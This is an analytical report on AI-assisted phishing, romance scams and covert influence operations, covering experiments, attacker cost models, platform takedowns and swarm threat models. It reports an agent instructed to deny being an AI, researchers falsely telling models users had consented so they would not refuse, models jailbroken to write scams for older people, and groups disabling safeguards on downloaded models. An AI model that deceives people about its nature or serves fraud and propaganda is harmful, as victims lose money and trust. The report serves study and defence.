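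Personal detail also made people who didn't fall for the email less inclined to report it. Among responses other than opening the link, the share who would report the message fell from 37% to 28% between the lowest and highest levels of detail, while more people would delete it. This is bad for employers because one person's report can protect everyone else.

### Older volunteers

University staff and students are unusual targets for fraud, and older people lose a great deal of money to it. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link.

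This experiment is simpler than the other two because the emails came from templates, without research into individuals, and no comparison group received human-written scams. It therefore shows that commercial models can produce emails that some older people click on, but not that AI makes such emails more effective. The volunteers had agreed to a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

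The researchers also measured how often six models would help write scams aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least one kind of request 70% of the time or more.

### A week of messages from a stranger

Some frauds depend on a relationship. In romance-baiting, scammers befriend or court someone over weeks, then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could do the befriending.

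The 22 participants believed they were chatting with two people on WhatsApp, but one of the two was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They chatted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days, and the conversations stayed platonic. The agent didn't research participants beforehand. It learned about them from what they told it and kept summaries of earlier days. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

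The agent persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also trusted the agent more overall, and the difference was clearest in emotional trust. They sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. The researchers had told the agent to deny being an AI, and the few participants who suspected it was one and asked accepted its denials.

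With 22 people, those percentages amount to ten installations against four. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, far less practised than professional scammers. The participants had also agreed to talk every day, whereas a real target can stop replying after the first message.

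After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But the participants may also have noticed something odd earlier and had no reason to act on it. If so, a simple warning might protect people better than the results suggest.

The team also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust, before senior colleagues took over to get the money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described an operation that had automated the whole relationship.

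### What cheap tailoring changes

A criminal who tailors messages has to decide who is worth the effort. Heiding and colleagues model this decision by comparing what an attempt is likely to earn with what it costs. In simplified form, an attempt pays when

$$p \times q \times m > w \times t + C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the target clicks, $q$ is the chance that a click leads to money, and $m$ is the amount. The attacker's hourly wage is $w$, the time spent in hours is $t$, and $C$ covers computing and other expenses for each email.

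The click rate of 54% comes from the 2024 experiment, but several other numbers are assumptions:

- A successful attack earns $136, an industry estimate.
- Of those who click, 2.35% lose money. The researchers had no reliable figure for fraud, so they borrowed this one from legitimate online marketing.
- The attacker's time is worth $5.47 an hour, roughly the average Russian wage.
- An expert spends half an hour on each email. The AI needs one minute of a person's time and five cents in expenses.

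An attempt then earns 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73 on average. The expert's half hour costs $2.74, so each attempt loses about a dollar. The AI's attempt costs 14 cents, so it makes a profit of about $1.60.

With the same numbers, an attack breaks even when the victim loses an amount equal to its cost divided by its chance of success, $p \times q$. That amount is about $216 for the expert and $11 for the AI. Under these assumptions, anyone likely to lose an amount between the two is an unprofitable target for a human spear phisher but a profitable one for an AI.

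An attacker also has to build the tool, which the researchers assume costs $16,120. The attacker recovers this after about 10,000 targets. Recovering it would take about 2,900 targets if 7.9% of clicks led to money, and about 54,000 if only 0.6% did.

The click rates from the 2026 field study make AI look less profitable. With a 10% click rate and the other assumptions unchanged, the smallest worthwhile prize for the AI rises to about $60, and recovering the cost of the tool takes around 90,000 targets. The human in that study needed only seven minutes per email and got far more clicks, so for a worker on the same low wage the smallest worthwhile prize falls to about $114. This makes the range of people whom only an AI would target much narrower. The AI's advantage is then mostly volume. At seven minutes per email, a person writes fewer than 70 in an eight-hour day, while the AI wrote to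 thousands of people.

In scams that depend on long relationships, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model, and that this was the main barrier to automation. These scammers already choose their targets by the reasoning in the formula. Befriending someone takes weeks of work, so they drop people early who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts. If the conversations became cheap enough, scammers would have less reason to leave those people alone.

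### From a click to a loss

Clicking a link is only the first step of a fraud. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tracked 684 people at an educational organisation who received AI-written phishing emails. Of these, 87 clicked and 35 went on to enter data, so more than half of those who clicked did not enter any data. An attacker who steals a password still has to get into an account and move money out of it before the victim suffers a financial loss. Participants in Francia and colleagues' survey were also often suspicious of what an email asked them to do, even when the personal details were right.

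Mail filters stop many phishing attempts before anyone can click. Language models may improve these filters. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But a filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in a hundred, which is enough to annoy users, would probably also have flagged none of the 18. Heiding and Lermen are more pessimistic about filters that judge the text alone, because a fraudulent message can be identical to an honest one and attackers can revise theirs until it passes. They prefer systems that verify the sender.

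Romance scams are particularly hard to filter because the early messages are friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none correctly identified any of the conversations. One of the tools had caught nearly 98% of simulated tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency.

Banks can still block a payment after a scam has fooled the victim. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's test emails told them he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. This safeguard is probably less effective against romance-baiting, where victims make the transfers themselves and believe they are investing.

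Official statistics on fraud losses don't isolate the effect of AI. According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. These figures cover all online fraud, whether or not the criminals used a language model. Francia and colleagues add that the main sources on phishing count different things, such as complaints to the FBI or confirmed breaches, so they can't reliably show whether attacks are becoming more targeted.

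## Covert AI accounts on social media, 2025–2026

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change what an audience believes or does. Its operators have to reach many people repeatedly, and they often use fake accounts that pose as ordinary members of the public. Somebody has to open those accounts, write the posts and answer the replies, so labour costs have always limited the size of these operations. Language models can take over the writing, and agents might take over the rest of the work.

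It is hard to tell how widely covert AI accounts are used, because their operators hide and the people who catch them publish only part of what they know. One of the few cases with fully described methods came from a university.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post opinions, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. In April 2025, the forum's volunteer moderators announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over about four months, using accounts that posed as ordinary users. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI text, and neither the moderators nor the posters knew about the experiment until it was over.

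For each post, language models wrote several candidate replies and the researchers' program picked the most promising. In one version, the models saw only the post. In another, a separate model first read the poster's Reddit history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A third used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. A researcher read each comment before it was posted, so these accounts were less independent than the agents of 2026.

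The models often invented identities that suited their arguments. These included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers' instructions also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent, presumably to stop the models from refusing.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that about 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of the specially trained model's and 3% of comments by humans. Tailoring comments to guesses about the poster therefore added almost nothing. Hackenburg's team found much the same in their 2025 experiments.

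The researchers dropped their plans to publish because of how they had treated people, not because anyone had found an error, so the figures never went through peer review. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

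Even if the figures are correct, they don't show that AI argues three to six times better than people do. The human baseline includes quick, low-effort remarks, while the AI accounts always wrote a full argument. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, the researchers didn't randomly assign posters to a human or an AI. Posters also award deltas publicly, on a forum for people who want to hear the other side, and the researchers didn't measure whether the new opinions lasted.

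Because the accounts used invented identities, the experiment also can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of false testimony. Either may have persuaded someone who changed their mind about sexual violence after hearing from a supposed survivor. The distinction hardly matters to a propagandist, who can use both. The experiment does show that AI-written comments could pass as human on a forum full of people who enjoy picking arguments apart. Reddit's own systems did better than its users, and Lee said they had detected many of the accounts.

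### A model that decided when to press "like"

Also in April 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake political personas for several clients. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*, some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others pushed cultural themes to Iranian audiences, or supported politicians in Albania and Kenya.

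The service used Claude to write and to decide whether each persona should like, comment on or share a given post. Each persona had a structured profile that kept its character consistent. When real users accused an account of being a bot, it often answered with humour or sarcasm. The operators aimed to build credibility slowly rather than go viral.

An account looks more like a member of the community, and less like an advertisement, when it reacts to other people's posts in character instead of only publishing its own messages. Choosing those reactions used to take a person's time, because someone had to read the posts and judge which ones the persona would care about. Delegating that judgment to AI lets a small staff keep many accounts looking active.

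The operators used a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company could read their requests, recognise the pattern and ban them. Operators can avoid this scrutiny by running a model themselves.

### Agents built on downloaded models

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 18 September 2026) reports that several groups have built AI agents on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. In most cases, the groups turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

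US officials and security researchers attributed two of the campaigns to state-backed groups in Iran and China, and two to private companies in Israel. The officials called the campaigns crude, but described them as among the first in which agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating the messages. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that, according to the officials, China had tested the same methods.

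The claim that agents ran the campaigns with minimal human involvement rests mainly on anonymous officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. They may well have good evidence, because intelligence agencies can sometimes observe an operator's own computers, whereas a platform sees only what the accounts do. But outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the agents' instructions or a log of their actions.

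"Autonomous" can also describe different degrees of human control. An operator might choose the goal and the personas and leave the rest to the agents, or might approve every post before it appears. Both arrangements save labour, but only the first would let one person run thousands of accounts.

### Is Meta's Iranian network the same one?

A month earlier, the *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had described an Iranian operation that looks very similar. The report covers networks that Meta removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. The Iranian network had 35 accounts and targeted Americans. The officials' description, as reported in The Indian Express's shortened version of the Times article, matches Meta's on nearly every point except the role of AI.

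| | US officials and researchers | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Active | First half of 2026 | Removed in a round of investigations mainly from the first half of 2026 |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400, on Instagram |
| Claimed identities | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
| Activity | Spread popular memes and anti-Republican views, tagged journalists and politicians | Ran meme accounts with anti-Republican and other political content, tagged journalists and politicians |
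| Role of AI | Agents created the accounts | AI generated some of the content |

The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* says Axios had previously reported on the Iranian campaign in the Times article, and Axios had reported on Meta's network. This and the follower counts make it very likely that the campaign and the network are the same operation.

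If so, they disagree about what was new. Meta describes human operators who posed as Americans, managed the accounts and produced the content. It doesn't mention agents in this case, and its example of automation is an Israeli network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* describes the tactics as not especially novel. The officials may know something that Meta doesn't know or chose not to publish. Or the article's general description of agents opening accounts may fit some of the four campaigns better than others.

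The network's size doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent ran it, because one person could run 35 accounts by hand and so could one agent. The operation may also have had accounts on other platforms, which Meta would not have counted, but Meta usually mentions when a network is active elsewhere and doesn't here.

The network's follower count was large for a state-backed campaign, but it is weak evidence of influence. People follow meme accounts for the jokes, and some of the followers may be fake accounts. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the network had achieved "moderate" reach and that engagement was "meaningful but limited". The operators wrote to well-known politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, but none agreed.

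### IntelEye's experiment

The clearest description of agents at work comes from IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, because its co-founder spoke on the record. Former employees of NSO Group, the spyware maker, founded the Tel Aviv firm in 2023. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, the company bought about 10,000 social media accounts and gave roughly 1,000 of them to agents running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The agents commented on posts and videos about Israel's October 2026 election and tried to start conversations with other users. Some supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

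Maor Sellek, IntelEye's co-founder, told the Times that the company does not run influence campaigns. He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect such misuse. He conceded that the company should have told the platforms. Meta called the activity an apparent attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms and said that its automated systems had removed most of them.

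IntelEye's explanation is possible. Posting on both sides makes more sense for a test than for a candidate's campaign, but it also makes sense for anyone who wants to inflame an argument or sell engagement. The explanation would be much more convincing if the company published its methods and results. Even if it is true, research of this kind has the same ethical problem as the Zurich experiment, on a larger scale and closer to an election, because the people who argued with the accounts didn't know they were taking part in a study.

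IntelEye bought its accounts, so agents did not handle every stage in at least one of the four campaigns. Sellek said that the model had chosen the topics and wording without direct human involvement. His statement is the best public evidence of autonomy in any of the campaigns, because he is a named source with first-hand knowledge. But a company accused of meddling in an election also benefits from attributing the political content to the model.

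According to The Jerusalem Post, Sellek said the agents had left comments to boost engagement but had not been very successful.

### How Meta thinks AI is changing these operations

Meta had described the second Israeli campaign in August. The Times of Israel notes that the Times did not appear to have any information of its own about it. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and concluded that the network was probably working for several clients. The network's pages posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Britain, Togo and Iran. About 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts.

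The network had two layers, which its operators called "Mother-Child". The main accounts published the messages, and clusters of cruder fake accounts posted comments under them. An AI platform wrote these comments automatically to fit each post. They were meant more to make the main accounts look popular than to persuade anyone, because social media platforms show popular posts to more people. Some of the main accounts' followers may also have been fakes from the same network.

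This is automation, but the AI only wrote the comments. The program sent posts to the AI platform, received suitable comments and published them. A full agent would also choose which posts to comment on, track what worked and change its approach. The four crude campaigns are consistent with Meta's assessment, which makes a similar distinction. Meta writes that AI is becoming part of the infrastructure of influence operations and is no longer just a tool for making content, but that it had not seen threat actors deploy agents "extensively at scale".

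Meta found that every network in the report used some form of generative AI to make content, which had been an occasional tactic a year earlier. The most elaborate example was a Russian operation built around a fake think tank. The operators invented analysts, investigative journalists and former officials, each with an AI-generated face, biography and talking videos. They also placed research papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites and spent about $6,400 on advertising. The operation had about 200 followers on Facebook and about 200 on Instagram.

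Many operators seem to be using AI to write better posts rather than more of them. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a research summary by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, tracked fake accounts linked to Russia and China on X from 2024 to 2026. The number of posts halved, while the number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country without a major increase. The company concludes that these actors are not widely using agents to open new accounts.

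The survey doesn't contradict the Times, since a survey of thousands of accounts could easily miss one small test, and it didn't cover Iran or other platforms. It also counts only accounts that the company recognised as fake, so any agents good enough to pass as human would be missing from the figures. But it suggests that the ease of generating text hasn't yet led to the flood of accounts that many people expected.

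### The argument about swarms

The case for expecting much worse comes from a group of 22 researchers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memories,
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
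- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need little human oversight, and
- can operate across several platforms.

Their argument starts with a weakness of traditional botnets, which gain visibility through repetition. The accounts post similar text at similar times, so a platform can spot them. Agents could give each account its own style and schedule and still push the same idea. They could also map who talks to whom, join the communities most likely to listen, and test thousands of wordings to see which spread. Because agents can run continuously, they could stay in a community for years.

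The researchers also argue that a swarm can fake widespread, independent agreement. Most people judge an idea partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they give more weight to agreement between people who seem to have reached it independently. For example, forty accounts in a gardening group, a parents' group and a football forum might all mention that they no longer trust the electoral commission. No single comment has to be persuasive if readers conclude that everyone is starting to have doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well one AI persuades one person in conversation, which is a different mechanism, so their results neither support nor undermine this part of the argument.

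Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional. Nobody has documented a swarm with all five traits acting on real people, and much of the evidence concerns separate capabilities, such as writing convincingly or coordinating with other agents. In a simulation described in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), agents copied their teammates' most successful posts without anyone telling them what to write.

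The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 had some of the traits of a swarm. The personas in Anthropic's case had consistent identities. IntelEye's agents needed little oversight, if Sellek is right, and worked on more than one platform. There is little public evidence that any of the campaigns adapted in real time, which is the trait that would make a swarm much more dangerous than a botnet.

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that employed people to run fake accounts, tried to influence the American election on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute much of the campaign's failure to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. However, the agency may have failed mainly because few people outside a small group wanted to read its posts. In that case, more accounts would add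 little unless they were also better at finding an audience.

### What platforms look for

Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to evade detection systems that look for similarity between accounts, but Meta reports that its methods still work. It says it found all the networks in its August report through behaviour, technical indicators and the connections between accounts.

Behavioural detection relies on statistics. Two strangers might happen to post about the same story within a minute of each other, but if 30 accounts do so every day for a month, chance is not a plausible explanation, whatever the posts contain. Meta describes two patterns that better-written posts would not have hidden: different accounts in a pro-Ukrainian network posted identical stories in very quick succession, and a Russian network renamed a set of dormant pages all at once, just before its campaign began.

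Agents can easily vary their timing and wording, so Schroeder and colleagues are probably right that this kind of evidence will weaken. Technical evidence is harder to remove, because every account needs an internet connection, a device and often a phone number, which a model can't produce by writing. The Iranian network that targeted Americans hid its origin by connecting only through American and Canadian proxy and hosting services, but Meta still found it. An operator can buy more addresses and devices, but this makes the operation more expensive.

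Operators can also buy accounts. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they were old enough to look genuine. A market like this explains why IntelEye did not need agents that could get past sign-up checks. It also supports a proposal in the *Science* paper to target businesses that sell fake accounts and engagement.

Meta's reassurance has two weaknesses. The company can only report on the networks it caught, so it could truthfully say that behavioural signals had exposed every known network even if it had missed many others. It also has an interest in appearing to control its platforms. To its credit, Meta warns that the defenders' advantage is "likely not indefinite".

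Detection can also come late. The Iranian meme accounts had gathered most of 80,000 followers before Meta removed them. Early removal defeats an operation that needs months to build trust, but one meant only to spread a rumour in the last week of a campaign may finish before its accounts are removed.

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect detection to be perfect either, but aim to make manipulation more expensive and discovery more likely. They propose continuous monitoring with public audits, because platforms earn money from engagement, which fake accounts inflate. They also suggest optional labels for posts that probably come from a swarm, and stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person. Requiring such proof would raise costs the most directly, but criminals can hijack verified accounts, and the requirement could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity. Schroeder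 and colleagues therefore recommend systems that verify a person without revealing who they are.

### The American midterms of November 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November were the first big test after these warnings. In mid-October, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that US officials feared foreign governments would use AI to plan campaigns against the vote, although it wasn't clear that they were doing so. At about the same time, X said it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to suspected Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns, according to Steinfeld's *US-Midterms*, a report for the German broadcaster ZDF.

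Early assessments suggest that foreign operations made little difference to the US midterms. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but the efforts appeared minimal overall and did not show the expected surge around election day. Graphika, a social network analysis company, found three groups of China-linked accounts on X that drew most of their attention from one another. The Democrats won by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted, so a hidden campaign is not needed to explain the result.

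UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports that Cyabra, a firm that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, analysed 168,000 accounts that discussed six campaigns in five states between 31 August and 19 October. Cyabra classified about 19,300 of them, or 11%, as fake or coordinated, and roughly one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. However, posts by real users received 99.8% of views on X.

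The figure for posts covers four platforms and the figure for views covers only one, so they can't be combined exactly. If a ninth of the posts on X were also inauthentic, the average fake post there received about a sixtieth as many views as a genuine one. Fake replies may have mattered more than this ratio suggests, because anyone reading the original post might see them. In Georgia, fake accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by two candidates for governor.

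Cyabra's figures don't show how many of these accounts an AI was running, or where they came from. One account in Kansas posted nearly 11,000 times within months of its creation, often at exactly the same time of day, which looks like the work of simple scheduling software. A Cyabra vice-president said that real people were behind some of the others. As a vendor, the company also has a commercial reason to find many fakes, and its software can misclassify an unusually active person as fake.

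It is too early to rule out a successful operation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and that those targeted have reasons to keep quiet. An undetected swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe would not appear in these assessments. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) also treats it as an open question whether foreign campaigns change public opinion, even though AI can increase the amount and quality of what they publish.

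Votes may also be the wrong thing to measure. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that the bigger danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, because people who know that fakes are common can dismiss real evidence as invented. Schroeder and colleagues write that some operators may be happy to get caught, since news of fake accounts leads people to suspect genuine ones. Researchers would need several years of data from social media companies to find out whether this is happening, and Ahmed called their dependence on those companies "problematic".

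## The Russian front organisation OpenAI disclosed in October 2026

Many warnings about AI propaganda assume that clumsy writing used to hold influence operations back. A Russian operator who writes bad Spanish gives himself away, and a language model can write good Spanish for him. If writing were the main obstacle, operations that use AI to write most of their propaganda should be the most successful.

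OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a group in Russia that got a story into the Peruvian and Polish press and drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. But the group used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to its own superiors. OpenAI also describes an Iranian group that relied much more on ChatGPT's writing.

### A research centre with unwitting staff

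OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" and banned its accounts. The group tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It also appears to have run an organisation called the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

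The centre's head, Mia Clark, did not exist. The operators used her name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI found more than 60 articles that the centre had published and concluded that its employees did not know they were working for Russians.

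The evidence that the group controlled the centre comes from the group's own reports. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing NBC News, the operators used ChatGPT to write these reports, which discussed salaries, hiring and firing. Outside observers would have had little reason to write about the centre's payroll.

A group that wanted to smear Ukraine paid for genuine research about India, probably in part because real work gives an institution a reputation it can use later. The International Burke Institute, a Russian front that OpenAI had exposed in August, tried to get this reputation more cheaply. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’*, reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website were copies of other people's work. Anyone could have discovered the fraud by searching for a sentence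 from one of the copies, but the same search would not have raised suspicion about the Social Research Center's articles.

Russian operators hid behind real organisations and writers before ChatGPT existed. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, an NPR report, says OpenAI compared the centre to a fake news outlet from 2020. That outlet had links to the Internet Research Agency, the company behind the Twitter accounts of 2016. OpenAI did not say who ran Dark Clark. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a reported successor to the agency's network, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That suggests a connection, but they may have been researching a rival.

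### A forged instruction to Peruvian schools

The operation's widest-reaching story began with an email to schools. The operators say that in May 2026 they set up an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority in Lima, and used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for fighting for independence, but many Poles hate him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

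The operators claimed that some schools complied and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event had taken place, and the story then appeared in Poland. KIOS reports that a far-right member of the European Parliament responded there by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

The operators never had to change anyone's mind about Ukraine. The schools followed what looked like an official instruction, journalists could report a real event, and the politician could react to their reports. A fact-checker who rang the school would have confirmed the story, and would have found the deception only by asking who had sent the email. The method is closer to phishing than to the debates in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

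The group tried similar forgeries in Ecuador and Bolivia. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom describes a claim that schools in Ecuador had received a fake official email and held a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the founder of the private military company Blackwater. Ecuadorian media carried matching reports, and the education ministry issued a denial. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators circulated a fake recording in which a water company employee warned of an imminent state of emergency and a cut to the water supply. The Bolivian government also issued a denial.

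The operators' reports are not reliable evidence of what they achieved. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The press reports and official denials are much better evidence because the operators did not write them, but they show only that an event happened or a rumour existed, not that this group caused it.

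### What the operators used ChatGPT for

In most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russian operators using its models to make campaign material. But Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* says the model helped with some fake documents, scripts for audio recordings, and texts in the language and institutional style of a particular country. Fluency is useful for this work because a fake email from an education authority has to sound real.

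OpenAI could only see what the group did with ChatGPT, and the operators may have written other material with another company's model or one they had downloaded. Lautman says a July investigation found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, although nobody has connected those accounts to Dark Clark. Still, the centre's employees seem to have produced most of its research, so at least that part of the operation was probably not written mainly with AI.

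Propagandists may commonly use AI for office work. DiResta writes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Such work saves staff time but doesn't add to the messages the public sees. It also leaves a record with the AI company. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught.

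### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI gave Dark Clark a rating of five out of six on the Breakout Scale, its highest since it began publishing such reports. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, published the scale in 2020 as a way to compare operations when nobody can measure their effect on opinion. It tracks how far a message has travelled beyond the place where the operators put it:

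1. The message stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond a single community on each.
3. It spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Media outside those platforms, such as newspapers or broadcasters, pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
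6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Most operations that OpenAI has described scored near the bottom of the scale. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, none of the five in the company's May 2024 report scored above two.

Dark Clark reached category five because, as CNA reports, there was evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The Polish politician's proposal would have pointed to category six if it had become policy, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The school event was arguably a concrete action, but the schools were obeying a forged order, whereas the scale describes what happens as a message spreads.

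The scale is most useful as a warning that a story has spread beyond the operators' own accounts, so that deleting those accounts will no longer stop it. The rating does not measure persuasion or audience size. An article in a small magazine can put an operation in category four even if hardly anyone reads it. The Iranian meme accounts that Meta removed might rate lower despite their large following, because no politician or news outlet took up their proposals. A politician can also raise an operation's rating by reacting to a false story, even if the reaction convinces no one that the story is true.

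### Seven invented journalists

The people behind the Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", wrote long English articles, mainly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They then had ChatGPT edit each draft to suit a particular publication and write an email offering it to the editor. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines.

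One of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but an editor could have found reason to doubt this in a minute. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), Instagram's transparency page showed that his account was based in Iran.

Some articles didn't have to get past an editor. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a stronger example of an outlet publishing the fake authors. NBC News found at least 21 articles there by four of them, KIOS reports. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly two million followers on Facebook, according to Antoniuk.

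The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments typically drew single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI put the articles in category four and the comments in category two.

This comparison is more informative than most because the operators, the subject and the model were the same. The comments didn't fail for lack of fluency. The articles travelled further because they appeared in places that already had readers. (A long article also differs from a short comment in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.)

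However, the Iranian case also shows that writing can be an obstacle. Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled more a few years ago. The Russians avoided the problem by paying local people to write. In both cases, good text helped to get articles published, but someone still had to find outlets with an audience.

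### Reach as the bottleneck

OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years. Those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Part of this pattern follows from how the Breakout Scale is defined, since press coverage raises an operation's rating. But independent figures from social media also support the pattern. Two Six Technologies found that the typical covert Russian or Chinese account on X received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers, but even they averaged only about 20 reactions per post.

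Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) describes a network of about 70 AI-powered fake news sites on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the number of sites doesn't measure how many people read them.

Simple arithmetic shows why reach matters so much. If only the people who talk with a persuasive agent change their views, the average change across the whole audience is

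$$\text{average shift} = r \times e$$

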